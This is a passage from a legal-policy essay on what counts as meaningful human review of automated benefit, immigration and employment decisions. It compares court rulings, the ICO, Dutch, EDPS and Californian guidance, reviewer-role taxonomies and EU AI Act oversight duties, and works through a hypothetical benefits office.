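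This describes a reviewer's job much more fully than anything in the invented benefits office. Because the adviser's role had been written down, the court had an interview duty, a power to correct and a monitoring system to assess, and it could reasonably conclude that the adviser did more than sign off on decisions.

Most of these facts are still about how the AMS designed the process. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. But the AMS had run only a pilot, which advisers could choose whether to use, and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. By 2025, no working system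 existed in which anyone could look for such indications. A court that wanted proof of real review could have reached the opposite decision on the same evidence.

The ruling has had little practical effect on jobseekers because AMAS was no longer in use, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that the service would not revive AMAS and estimated the value of the lost work at around €2.5 million. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

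### Reasons that software wrote

Written reasons are often the best evidence a court has of what an official thought. In a system like Canada's, where judges ask whether a decision is reasonable in light of its reasons and the record, those reasons are almost the only evidence. When software writes them, it is therefore harder for the court to tell what the reviewer thought.

Chinook includes a generator that supplies notes for refusals. According to Meurrens on Immigration, officers who open the program see a message that it does not replace reading the documents. If the generated notes do not match their reasons for refusing, they should "write an individual note". But a conscientious officer who compares the generated note with the file and finds that it fits will leave the same text as an officer who never made the comparison.

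Officials used standard paragraphs long before they had language models, and such paragraphs are not unlawful in themselves. If a claimant's lawyer finds the same three sentences in thirty refusals, the repetition is some evidence that nobody considered that claimant's case individually. A language model can remove this evidence by writing different reasons for each claimant, mentioning details such as their employer, dates of work and payslip. The reasons then look like the product of careful reading even if no person has read the file.

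In 2024, Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation contracted with Google for a system to help with a backlog of unemployment benefit appeals. Gizmodo reported that September that a generative model would analyse the hearing transcript and other evidence, then draft a ruling. Officials hoped to cut the time needed to write a ruling from hours to minutes, and they promised that a human referee would check every draft before a ruling was issued.

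Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that the department would save that much time only if the review was cursory. The objection is fair, but it depends on how referees spend those hours. A referee who conducted the hearing already knows the evidence and may spend most of the time typing and formatting, so checking a draft while the hearing is still fresh would be much faster than writing one. But if the referee has conducted thirty other hearings since, checking the draft properly means going back to the transcript, which takes up much of the time saved.

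Errors of fact are the greatest concern, because a court may be unable to correct them. Under Nevada's unemployment law, courts must accept the findings of fact of the state's Board of Review, the next level of appeal, if evidence supports them and there is no fraud. Suppose a claimant testified that she told her manager she was ill before missing a shift, and the manager denied it. The model drafts a finding that the manager was more credible, and the referee signs it. If the Board upholds the finding, a court must normally accept it because the manager's testimony supports it. The rule exists because someone who heard the witnesses is better placed to judge them than a court reading a transcript. If the referee merely adopted the draft, the court is deferring to software that also worked only from a transcript.

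A referee could have reached the same view of the witnesses before seeing the draft, and judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted. But a court cannot tell from the final ruling whether the referee formed that view independently or took it from the draft. In ordinary reasons, a court may find traces of how the official reached the decision. Reasons drafted by a model are evidence about the official only to the extent that the official checked them, which is what the court is trying to find out.

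### The drivers who did not have to prove it

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result in April 2023, when it examined Uber's description of its human reviewers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts in the UK and Portugal after its systems detected signs of fraud, and the drivers asked for information about the logic behind the decisions. The GDPR gives people a right to such information about solely automated decisions, so the court had to decide whether people at Uber had really been involved.

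Uber described a process that sounds more careful than the one in the benefits office. Its software flagged suspicious activity, a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber permanently deactivated an account. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge, and the drivers had not had a personal conversation with them. The requirement that two people agree did little to show otherwise, because two people who accept the software's signal without examining it will always agree.

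This was a private-law case about data protection, and Uber had to support its claim that people had taken the decisions. The court found that Uber had not provided enough evidence of what the people in Kraków did, but it did not find that any of them had been careless. As a private company, Uber could not rely on a presumption of regularity. Only Uber could have supplied the missing evidence, because the drivers had no way of knowing who had looked at their accounts, what those people saw on their screens or how long they took.

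The burden of proof decides who loses when there is too little evidence, and there is often very little evidence of a reviewer's attention. If the drivers had needed to prove that the review was symbolic, Uber's silence about its employees' qualifications would have counted against them. In *Haghshenas*, evidence that an officer had made the decision was enough to defeat the argument about software, whereas in Amsterdam similar evidence about the Kraków team was only the start of the inquiry.

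A public authority may not always have the easier position, because the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance applies to it as well. A claimant who sues under data protection law may therefore be able to make the authority support its account of the review with evidence, as the drivers did. In an ordinary judicial review of the same refusal, she would probably have to overcome the presumption first. The outcome could then depend on which kind of claim her lawyer chose, even though the officer's conduct was the same.

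If the burden did fall on the benefits authority, its logs and training records would not show that the officer had opened the payslip.

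## First view: test every decision for meaningful human involvement

Data protection regulators mostly want the law to settle these disputes one decision at a time. In their view, someone should be able to establish whether a person was meaningfully involved in the refusal that the woman in the benefits office received.

The best reason for this view is that the claimant has only one claim. The authority might prove that it trains its officers well and that its software is usually right, even if the officer never opened her file. Testing each decision means examining the refusal of her claim, so the authority cannot pass the test by pointing to careful work on other people's claims.

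Regulators also argue that a test tells organisations what to do. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) says that the ICO's new guidance will give organisations certainty while strengthening protection for individuals, and that there is evidence that organisations now implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. A general test can also fit very different cases. Three minutes may be enough for a claimant with one employer and one payslip, but far too short for a self-employed claimant with four sources of income. A statutory minimum of ten minutes would waste time on the simple claim and might still be too short for the complicated one.

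### The ICO's draft criteria

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) contains the most detailed British version of the test. It lists five criteria, which the ICO expects the reviewer to apply to every decision about a person.

The reviewer must assess the decision before the organisation applies it to the person, while the recommendation can still change. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful involvement there. By the same reasoning, an excellent appeals team would not turn a benefits office's automated refusals into assisted decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it critical to distinguish human involvement, which is part of making a decision, from human intervention, which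 is a safeguard that follows a solely automated one.

The reviewer should also have the ability to influence the outcome and, separately, the "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The ICO does not explain the difference. Ability probably refers to what the reviewer can do in practice, and authority to what they are permitted to do. An officer might have permission to overturn any recommendation but work on a screen whose only button is "confirm". Or the screen might have an override button that the manager has told everyone not to use.

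Reviewers need enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. For the benefits officer, this might mean knowing that the software tends to misread payslips from people paid weekly. The ICO connects this need for training to the statutory duty to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. Profiles are often complex, so reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge the results.

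Finally, the reviewer should take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". This wording may be narrower than the ICO intended. If the software never read the woman's payslip, its recommendation was not based on the payslip. An officer could then check every item the software used and still miss the one document that proves her claim.

The ICO also says that spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If officers properly read 12 of the day's 120 claims, the other 108 are solely automated. Designing the system and typing in the data do not count either, and the ICO made the same point about design to employers in its recruitment work. Organisations should record how the human was involved, but the ICO covers this in one sentence and does not specify the record's form or level of detail.

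All of this is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and in mid-November still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous version remains available until the ICO finalises the update, according to its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Regulations in force since 12 May also require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026), but the Privacy Laws & Business newsletter *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still carried an article on what to expect from it.

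### The minister's power to define the test

A minister could make much of this guidance unnecessary by using Article 22D of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) to declare what counts as meaningful involvement. The minister could declare that a refusal has no meaningful involvement unless an officer opened the claimant's evidence, which would give the benefits office the definite rule it lacks, but could also use the same power to declare that a click is enough.

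A commentator in the Law Gazette worried about the second possibility, that the minister could deem involvement meaningful even though no human decision-maker had actively reviewed the decision. The commentator seems to have been writing about an earlier bill with the same power, and Article 22D would also allow this, with Parliament's approval. Article 22D also lets the minister declare that a type of decision does or does not have a "similarly significant effect", and add to the safeguards in Article 22C, but not amend that article. The part of the Data Protection Act 2018 headed *Automated individual decision-making* contains a parallel power for law enforcement, which extends to decisions that an official reconsiders afterwards.

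The Secretary of State does not appear to have used the power in Article 22D. According to Digital Watch, the May 2026 regulations require the Commissioner to write a code but do not define meaningful involvement.

### The Dutch questions

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its own guidance on 23 July 2025 under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), offers the guidance as practical help. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* overstates its force by describing it as requiring and mandating various things. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025) reports that the question of whether the guidance would be binding or only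 advisory came up in the consultation.

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft of March 2025, consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves. Under "human", the authority asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, could make the decision without the algorithm, and know basic statistics. In the authority's view, human reviewers are there to notice what software cannot. For example, a misplaced comma can make an ordinary payment look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected.

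One of its examples closely resembles one of the ICO's. In the ICO's version, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch version, the system flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The Dutch example shows what the reviewer adds, while the ICO's would read much the same if the manager had only glanced at the log and signed.

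The authority suggests testing whether reviewers have room for their own judgment by asking them to decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output and then comparing the results. In the benefits office, the officer might decide ten claims a week with the recommendation hidden. If those decisions were much more generous than the ones made with the recommendation visible, the authority would have some reason to think the software was steering the officer. It would still need to check that the two groups of claims were comparable.

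The questions under "technology and design" concern what the reviewer sees and in what order. A red risk score can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and the first information on the screen tends to anchor the reviewer's later judgment. To keep reviewers from falling into a routine, the authority suggests varying how results appear, or mixing randomly chosen people into the group the algorithm has selected for investigation, so that a reviewer cannot assume every file is suspicious.

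Under "process", the authority asks how much time reviewers usually have, how many assessments they make each day, and whether they must complete a minimum number. It sets no time limit because the right one depends on context. It also asks how often reviewers go against the algorithm and what happens to them when they do. Its example is Poland's public employment service, where a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers could overrule the algorithm but rarely did.

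The "governance" questions cover whether the organisation has written down its policy, whether reviewers helped to design the process, and whether anyone monitors the results. Monitoring can start with the override rate. The authority also describes "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. It warns that monitoring can backfire if reviewers become afraid to disagree with the algorithm.

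A regulator cannot examine an office's screen colours, handbook and staffing separately for each claimant, so the Dutch version of the test relies heavily on the general conditions in which reviewers work. This gives organisations more practical help than the ICO's list, but it focuses less on the woman's own refusal.

### California's definition, and a comparison

California's privacy regulator finalised binding rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, where the quoted term means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the rules' test, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and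 has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules apply to businesses, so a Californian benefits office would not have to follow them, but their drafting is useful here. Their test for human involvement has only three conditions, and the phrase "any other relevant information" would cover the payslip that the software missed.

| | ICO draft, March 2026 | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft, March 2025 | California regulations, 2025 |
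|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft guidance | Consultation text; final guidance followed in July 2025 | Binding on businesses |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect for the person | Before the final decision, possibly at several points | No separate rule |
| Power to change the outcome | Ability, discretion and authority | Authority that reviewers feel free to use | Authority to make or change the decision |
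| Knowledge | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How the system works, what data it uses and how often it errs | How to interpret and use the output |
| Information to consider | Data and factors on which the decision was based | All relevant data, including facts the system lacks | The output and any other relevant information |
| Spot checks | Not enough | Asks whether reviewers use discretion in every case | Not mentioned |
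| Time and workload | Not among the criteria | Time per case, daily numbers and targets | Not mentioned |
| Record | How the human was involved | Written policy, and the human's role in the impact assessment | None in the definition |

All three regulators want a reviewer who understands the output, considers relevant information and can change the result. They differ most on workload, since only the Dutch authority asks about the number of cases per day. An officer with 3.5 minutes per case would probably consider that the most important question.

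### The officer with 3.5 minutes

The hypothetical benefits office can satisfy the ICO's criteria on timing, ability, authority and training before the day's claims arrive, but it cannot show in advance that the officer will assess each claim and take the relevant data into account.

Whether that is possible depends on how complicated the claims are. Suppose 100 of the day's 120 claims are simple and take three minutes each to read and compare with the recommendation, while the other 20 are complicated and take twelve. The simple claims would take 300 minutes and the complicated ones 240, a total of 540 minutes in a 420-minute working day. The officer would be two hours short, the time needed to review 40 simple claims. Writing a one-minute note on each claim, to satisfy the ICO's sentence about records, would take another two hours.

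On these figures, the office cannot give every claim meaningful human involvement, however conscientious the officer is. The average of 3.5 minutes hides this because it is longer than a simple claim requires. Testing each decision reveals the shortage of time, since someone has to say which claims nobody read.

The test doesn't oblige a British authority to hire more officers. The authority could let the software decide 40 simple claims and give those claimants the Article 22C safeguards, as long as the decisions didn't involve health or other sensitive data. Telling the 40 claimants that a machine had decided their claims, and letting them ask for a person to look, would be more honest than treating 120 clicks as human review.

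### How much the test settles

An authority defending the 120 clicks could still find a lot of support in the criteria. Ability, authority and training describe what a reviewer can do, and they are the same whether the officer read the file or ignored it. The hiring manager in the ICO's recruitment case study had all three and still only glanced at the low-scoring candidates. California's definition also includes knowledge and authority, and only "review and analyse" describes what the person does.

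The criteria that do describe conduct are hard to observe. Taking data into account happens in the officer's head, and the ICO has not said what would demonstrate it. The ICO also expects the officer to apply the criteria each time, so officers must judge their own attention, and one who skimmed a file in 30 seconds may sincerely believe that was enough.

The ICO also calls the list non-exhaustive, so an organisation might meet all five criteria and still fail. The ICO does not say whether missing one criterion is enough to fail. Two competent lawyers could read the draft and disagree about whether the officer's 3.5 minutes count as meaningful involvement, so the promise of certainty for organisations looks optimistic.

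The organisation is also the first to apply the test to its own decisions. A more detailed list might have corrected some honest mistakes by employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry, but an authority that saves money by calling nominal review meaningful has a reason to interpret the list in its own favour.

The regulators can reasonably defend the open wording. Any fixed list encourages organisations to do only what it contains, and the Dutch authority is right that no single amount of time suits every decision. They can also defend the criteria about capacity, because a reviewer who cannot change the outcome is never meaningfully involved. An inspector can check whether the reviewer has that power in an afternoon by looking at the screen and the staff handbook. These criteria therefore rule out the worst arrangements with little effort, although they cannot distinguish a careful reviewer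 from a careless one.

For conduct, the regulators can point to practical methods such as the Dutch mystery shopping. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, collected more of them in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). They include a maximum workload for each shift, a record of every override, and regular planted errors to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. An office that did all this would know far more about its officers than the benefits authority does. But neither document requires anyone to produce this evidence. The EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal compliance tool, and the Dutch authority told organisations that its draft was not a checklist.

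On self-assessment, the regulators reply that an organisation must be able to defend its judgment later. A Dutch case supports them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised that public bodies may let software select people for checks without a specific law, provided that they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and that a person then meaningfully assesses the case. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, later reported the authority's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow selection by the Belastingdienst's systems, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it did. In a letter of 8 August 2025, apparently to the same body, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan under which being selected as a risk would have significant consequences only after such intervention.

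The authority could demand this without proving that any particular inspector had been careless, because a failure to demonstrate real review was enough. This gave it a considerable advantage over a claimant in judicial review, who has to overcome the presumption that officials did their work. But the concern covers both taxpayers whose cases nobody properly considered and those whose cases an inspector considered without leaving proof, so a taxpayer cannot learn from it whether anyone considered her own return.

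## Second view: define the reviewer's role and design the process around it

The tests in the first view apply to a decision already made. Crootof and colleagues place the basic mistake earlier, when a legislature or an agency adds a person to the process without deciding what that person is for. Nobody can tell whether the person is doing well, because there is no stated job to compare the work with. If the invented benefits authority had first decided that its officer was there to stop wrong refusals, a regulator could ask whether an officer can find a missed payslip in 3.5 minutes, and somebody could test this by timing officers on old files.

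The three professors argue that a law combining human and software decision-making should state the person's role and then regulate the whole process around it, including the interface and staffing. They take no side on whether people or software should decide.

### The MABA-MABA trap

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list to help designers divide work between people and automated systems. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that engineers call it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". People understand context, adapt to odd cases and can give reasons. Software is fast and stays consistent through repetitive work. A lawmaker worried about a weakness in the software can find the matching human strength on the list and add a person.

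Crootof and colleagues call this a trap because it assumes that the strengths simply add up. They accept that the strengths sometimes do, and mention the teams of people and computers that for a time played better chess than either could alone. But working beside software changes what the person has to do. The benefits officer watches for six errors in a stream of 120 claims instead of working out each one, and people are bad at watching for long periods. The officer also gets out of practice at deciding claims, which matters most when the software fails.

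The weaknesses of the officer and the software can also combine. A slow officer delays fast software, the officer's prejudices undo the software's consistency, and the software's speed leaves the officer no time to use any knowledge of context.

When such a combination fails, the person operating the system is the easiest to blame. In 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering by accident. The display showed which station had control in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

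### What the person might be for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles and divide the first into three forms. They intend the list as illustrative and don't approve of every role on it. The examples below apply the roles to the benefits office.

| Role | What the officer would do | What the officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Notice that the software missed a payslip | The evidence, time and the power to change the result |
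| Correcting for the situation | Depart from a recommendation that suits most claimants but not this one | Knowledge of the claimant's circumstances, and legal discretion |
| Correcting bias | Notice that the software treats one group unfairly | Figures covering many claims |
| Resilience | Stop the software when it malfunctions and decide claims by hand | A way to stop it, and recent practice |
| Justification | Explain the refusal to the claimant | Insight into why the software recommended it |
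| Dignity | Treat the claimant as a person, for instance by hearing her | Time with the claimant |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | The power, information and time to make it |
| Standing in | Show that somebody did something about automation | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A step that the software cannot skip |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might replace | Only to be employed |
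| Interface | Enter the claimant's answers and explain the result | Access to the system and an understanding of its terms |

Most laws on human review seem to be aimed at correcting errors. Michigan's experience shows why, and also how little a person's presence guarantees. The state's MIDAS software accused people of unemployment fraud and started taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught, but a 44% error rate in fraud accusations is still a serious problem.

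The benefits officer is poorly placed to correct bias. If the software refuses lone parents slightly too often, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, so an officer who sees one file at a time has little chance of noticing. Someone with the monthly totals could notice the pattern without reading individual files.

In the strong version of the argument from dignity, a decision is more respectful simply because a person made it. In the weak version, the person has to do something for the claimant, such as listen to her or take account of her circumstances. Only the weak version gives the officer any duties. The strong version is hard to defend in this office, because an officer who confirms a refusal without opening the file has shown the claimant no respect that she could recognise.

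An officer can be genuinely accountable if they have the power, information and time to decide. Without these, the officer is what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to absorb blame. Elish also uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame to protect the system, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are there only to show that somebody responded to a worry about automation.

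### Roles that get in each other's way

An authority has to choose among the roles because the officer doesn't have time for all of them. Spending ten minutes on the telephone with each of the 40 claimants whom the software would refuse would take 400 of the day's 420 minutes. The calls may do a lot for claimants' dignity and might turn up some errors, but the officer would have only 20 minutes left to check the other 80 claims.

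Friction causes a different conflict. A compulsory two-day wait before the office stops someone's benefit gives that person time to object, but the same wait before a first payment leaves a claimant without money for two more days. The authority has to decide which letters to delay.

Fear of blame can make reviewers less likely to correct errors. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult a risk score before supplying controlled drugs. The company behind the score insists that it doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so it is safer to follow it. A benefits officer whose manager investigates every overpayment, but never a wrong refusal, has much the same incentive.

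Sometimes the stated role isn't the real one. Staff who want to keep their jobs may say that they catch errors, which may well be true. But if the aim is fewer errors, the authority should also consider buying better software. Crootof and colleagues want such motives disclosed. They suggest that regulators offer lighter scrutiny to organisations that describe the human role accurately, and consider fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse.

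### A gate or a switch

The list of roles covers why a person is involved. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) ask the narrower question of what would happen if that person did nothing.

Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without it. This is what they mean by a human "in the loop", whom they compare to a gate. Involvement is corrective if the process produces decisions by default but a person can prevent, change or override them. This is what they mean by a human "on the loop", whom they compare to a switch.

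A compulsory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, because no letter goes out without it. Suppose the benefits officer goes home ill at noon. The afternoon's letters stay in the system if each one needs a click, but they all go out if the software sends every letter at five o'clock unless somebody stops it. The officer's screen and morning's work could look the same under either design.

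Ways to intervene also differ in when they take effect. A supervisor who monitors the queue of outgoing letters can stop a refusal letter before it reaches the woman. A supervisor who reads the weekly totals can only change how the software treats later claimants. A policy team can act in advance, for example by barring the software from recommending refusal when a payslip is unreadable, and then revise that limit as results come in.

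Gates vary in how much they let the person contribute. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the process but not otherwise affect the result. In endpoint action, the software does its work and the person finishes the process. In involved interaction, the person and the software go back and forth, so an officer could correct a misread payslip, have the software recalculate and then query the new result. They prefer the last arrangement because it gives the person the most chances to find a problem, though they concede that it makes the process less predictable. They also criticise Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act for not accounting for these differences.

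Baum and Laux read the restriction in Article 22 as naturally calling for a gate, and Article 14's requirement of effective oversight as calling for a switch, held by someone prepared and able to use it. An officer who clicks "confirm" 120 times is therefore a gate but not an overseer. They add that a well-run switch may protect people better than a gate that lets every decision through.

If an excellent supervisor monitors the software all day and stops a dozen bad letters but leaves the woman's refusal alone, the authority may have satisfied Article 14. Yet nobody contributed to her refusal, so it may still be a solely automated decision under Article 22, which needs a legal basis and safeguards. The articles differ less in practice than on paper, because under the EU's 2018 guidance, Article 22 already requires a person to have actual influence on the decision, not just be involved in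 the process. But an authority that has complied with one article shouldn't assume that it has complied with the other.

One person can hold both roles, and in a small office that may be unavoidable. Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to keep the process moving lacks distance from it. They suggest having someone else review the overall pattern, and showing the first person where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

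### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act would treat many benefits systems as high-risk, because Annex III lists AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. If the invented office were in an EU country, its duties under the Act would depend first on whether its software met that definition.

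Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. According to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), overseers must be able to learn what the system can and cannot do, read its results properly and keep in mind that people tend to trust such results too much. They must also have the power to ignore or reverse a result and to shut the system down. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the customer to carry out.

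Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to use the system according to the provider's instructions. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them.

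Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for leaving nobody responsible for the person and the software together. Providers had to design for oversight, and users only had to follow the manual. Article 26 of the adopted Act partly addresses this by requiring the authority to choose capable overseers. But the authority remains free to organise its staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Neither Article 14, which covers the provider's design duties, nor Article 26 sets how many claims an overseer should review per day, says which documents they must read or requires them to record why they agreed with the software.

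If the supplier's instructions required the office to allow ten minutes for each refusal, giving an officer only 3.5 minutes would breach Article 26. A supplier has little commercial reason to require a minimum time, because it makes the product look slower. An authority that wants one should probably put it in the contract before it buys.

The Act does discourage authorities from adding a powerless person to escape its rules. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, a system stays in the high-risk class under the European Commission's draft guidelines if the person added to the process can't overturn its output in practice.

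The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, but public bodies have a later deadline for older systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the Article 111(2) deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities as August 2030. An authority that installs new benefits software in 2028 must comply at once, while one that keeps an older system could have until 2 August 2030, unless it significantly changes the design first. Article 14 might therefore not protect a claimant refused by older software in 2029.

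The amending regulation that moved the dates, published on EUR-Lex, rewrote the Act's separate article on AI literacy. That article requires authorities to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The regulation did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26, so the more demanding duty for overseers in Article 26 remains.

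Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a summary of the Act. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, so it would be a sensible place to define the officer's role. Under the amendments, an authority may reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but if the earlier document says only that "an officer reviews each case", the new one can repeat that sentence without defining the officer's duties.

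### Designing the work

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four impact levels based on the harm they could cause. At the two higher levels, the process must include specific points at which people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. The directive specifies where people are needed more clearly than an instruction to "oversee" would, but it doesn't define the work they do at each point.

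The EDPS's 2025 paper covers that work in more detail, offering practical measures and disclaiming any legal interpretation. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues: the person needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override and intentions that fit the role. The paper connects the last condition to management. An officer who wants to be fair may stop trying if the team's targets reward speed.

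Several of the measures would help the woman with the payslip. The EDPS thinks a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, and hand the case to that person if necessary. Training should include examples of the system's failures and explain the aim of the review, including whether to look harder for wrong refusals or wrong approvals.

The paper also suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's, where time allows. A second reviewer can help, either by checking the first decision or by judging the case independently. Judging independently keeps the second reviewer from being anchored to the first decision, but it has to be funded. For routine work with few visible errors, the EDPS recommends short attention tests modelled on airport-style X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats into the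 images and immediately tells operators whether they found or missed them.

Crootof and colleagues find precedents in American safety regulation. Federal railroad rules are detailed enough to limit a display to seven colours, and they require companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. The benefits office also assumes that an officer can spot a contradiction in 3.5 minutes, but nobody has had to check this assumption because it was never written down.

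The professors recognise that the comparison with railways has limits. A regulator can count crashes, and people broadly agree that fewer are better. It is much harder to measure whether a process respected a claimant's dignity, or to settle what a fair result would have been. That is a good reason to begin with error correction in the benefits office, where the eligibility rules often determine the right answer.

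### A duty specification for the benefits officer

Suppose the authority chooses two roles for the officer, correcting errors and giving reasons. It could write:

The officer's job is to stop wrong decisions before they take effect and to give refused claimants a true reason. For each file, the officer reads the claim and the evidence, decides whether the claimant qualifies, and records that decision before seeing the software's recommendation. If the two differ, the officer rereads the evidence on the disputed point and makes the final decision. No manager may penalise the officer merely for disagreeing with the software. When refusing a claim, the officer names the condition the claimant does not meet and the evidence that shows it. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the officer asks the claimant or passes the file to a senior colleague, and does not refuse the claim in the meantime.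 The officer returns any file they did not have time to read. The team manager is responsible for the workload, the returned files and any pattern of errors across claims.

A reviewer can't handle all 120 claims this way in a 420-minute day. In the earlier example, the system recommended 80 grants and 40 refusals. If ten claims in each group are complicated, reviewing them all would take 660 minutes, using the earlier times of three minutes for a simple claim, twelve for a complicated one and one for each note. Reading all 40 refusals and writing the notes takes 250 minutes. Adding a random sample of 30 grants takes about 154 more on average, for a total of about 404 minutes, which leaves 16 for everything else.

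The queue would mix the 40 refusals with the 30 grants without showing which is which, so the officer would have to read each file to decide it. Deciding without a recommendation may well take longer than checking one, and sixteen spare minutes spread over 70 files is only about fourteen seconds each. The authority should therefore time the work before it promises anything.

No one would read the other 50 grants before they went out. Under the British regulator's approach to spot checks, those would be solely automated decisions, and the office would owe the claimants the corresponding safeguards. Some of the grants would also be wrong, and those claimants could face a demand for repayment months later. The EDPS suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, which would make better use of the sample than choosing files at random. The office could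 still check a few random files to find errors the software makes with high confidence.

The sentence about naming the evidence matters most for the woman who lost her flat. An officer who had to name the document showing she didn't qualify would have had a reason to look at the payslip. If the officer had refused her anyway, she would have had a specific statement to challenge.

### Does a written duty turn into a checklist?

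Managers may turn the specification into a form with a box marked "evidence read", and officers may learn to tick it whether or not they have read the evidence. Bauer argues that outsiders can see that an authority assigned a reviewer and provided training, but that this is a poor guide to whether the reviewer could catch a mistake. A longer list of duties may just add to what outsiders can see, without making reviewers better at catching mistakes.

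A list can also narrow the officer's attention. If the form mentions payslips and savings, an officer may pass over a hospital letter explaining why the claimant missed a deadline, which a curious officer might have read before the form existed. After a wrong decision, the officer can use the completed form as a defence, while the authority blames the officer. Crootof and colleagues themselves warned that the draft AI Act demanded so much of human overseers that it might overload them or set them up for blame.

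Defenders of written duties can answer that leaving the role undefined did not protect the officer's judgment, because the only task the office set was to click "confirm". The Polish job advisers described in the Dutch guidance had the power to overrule their software but hardly used it. According to the EDPS, reviewers are often unsure whether they are allowed to challenge an output. Written permission to do so would give these officers more freedom.

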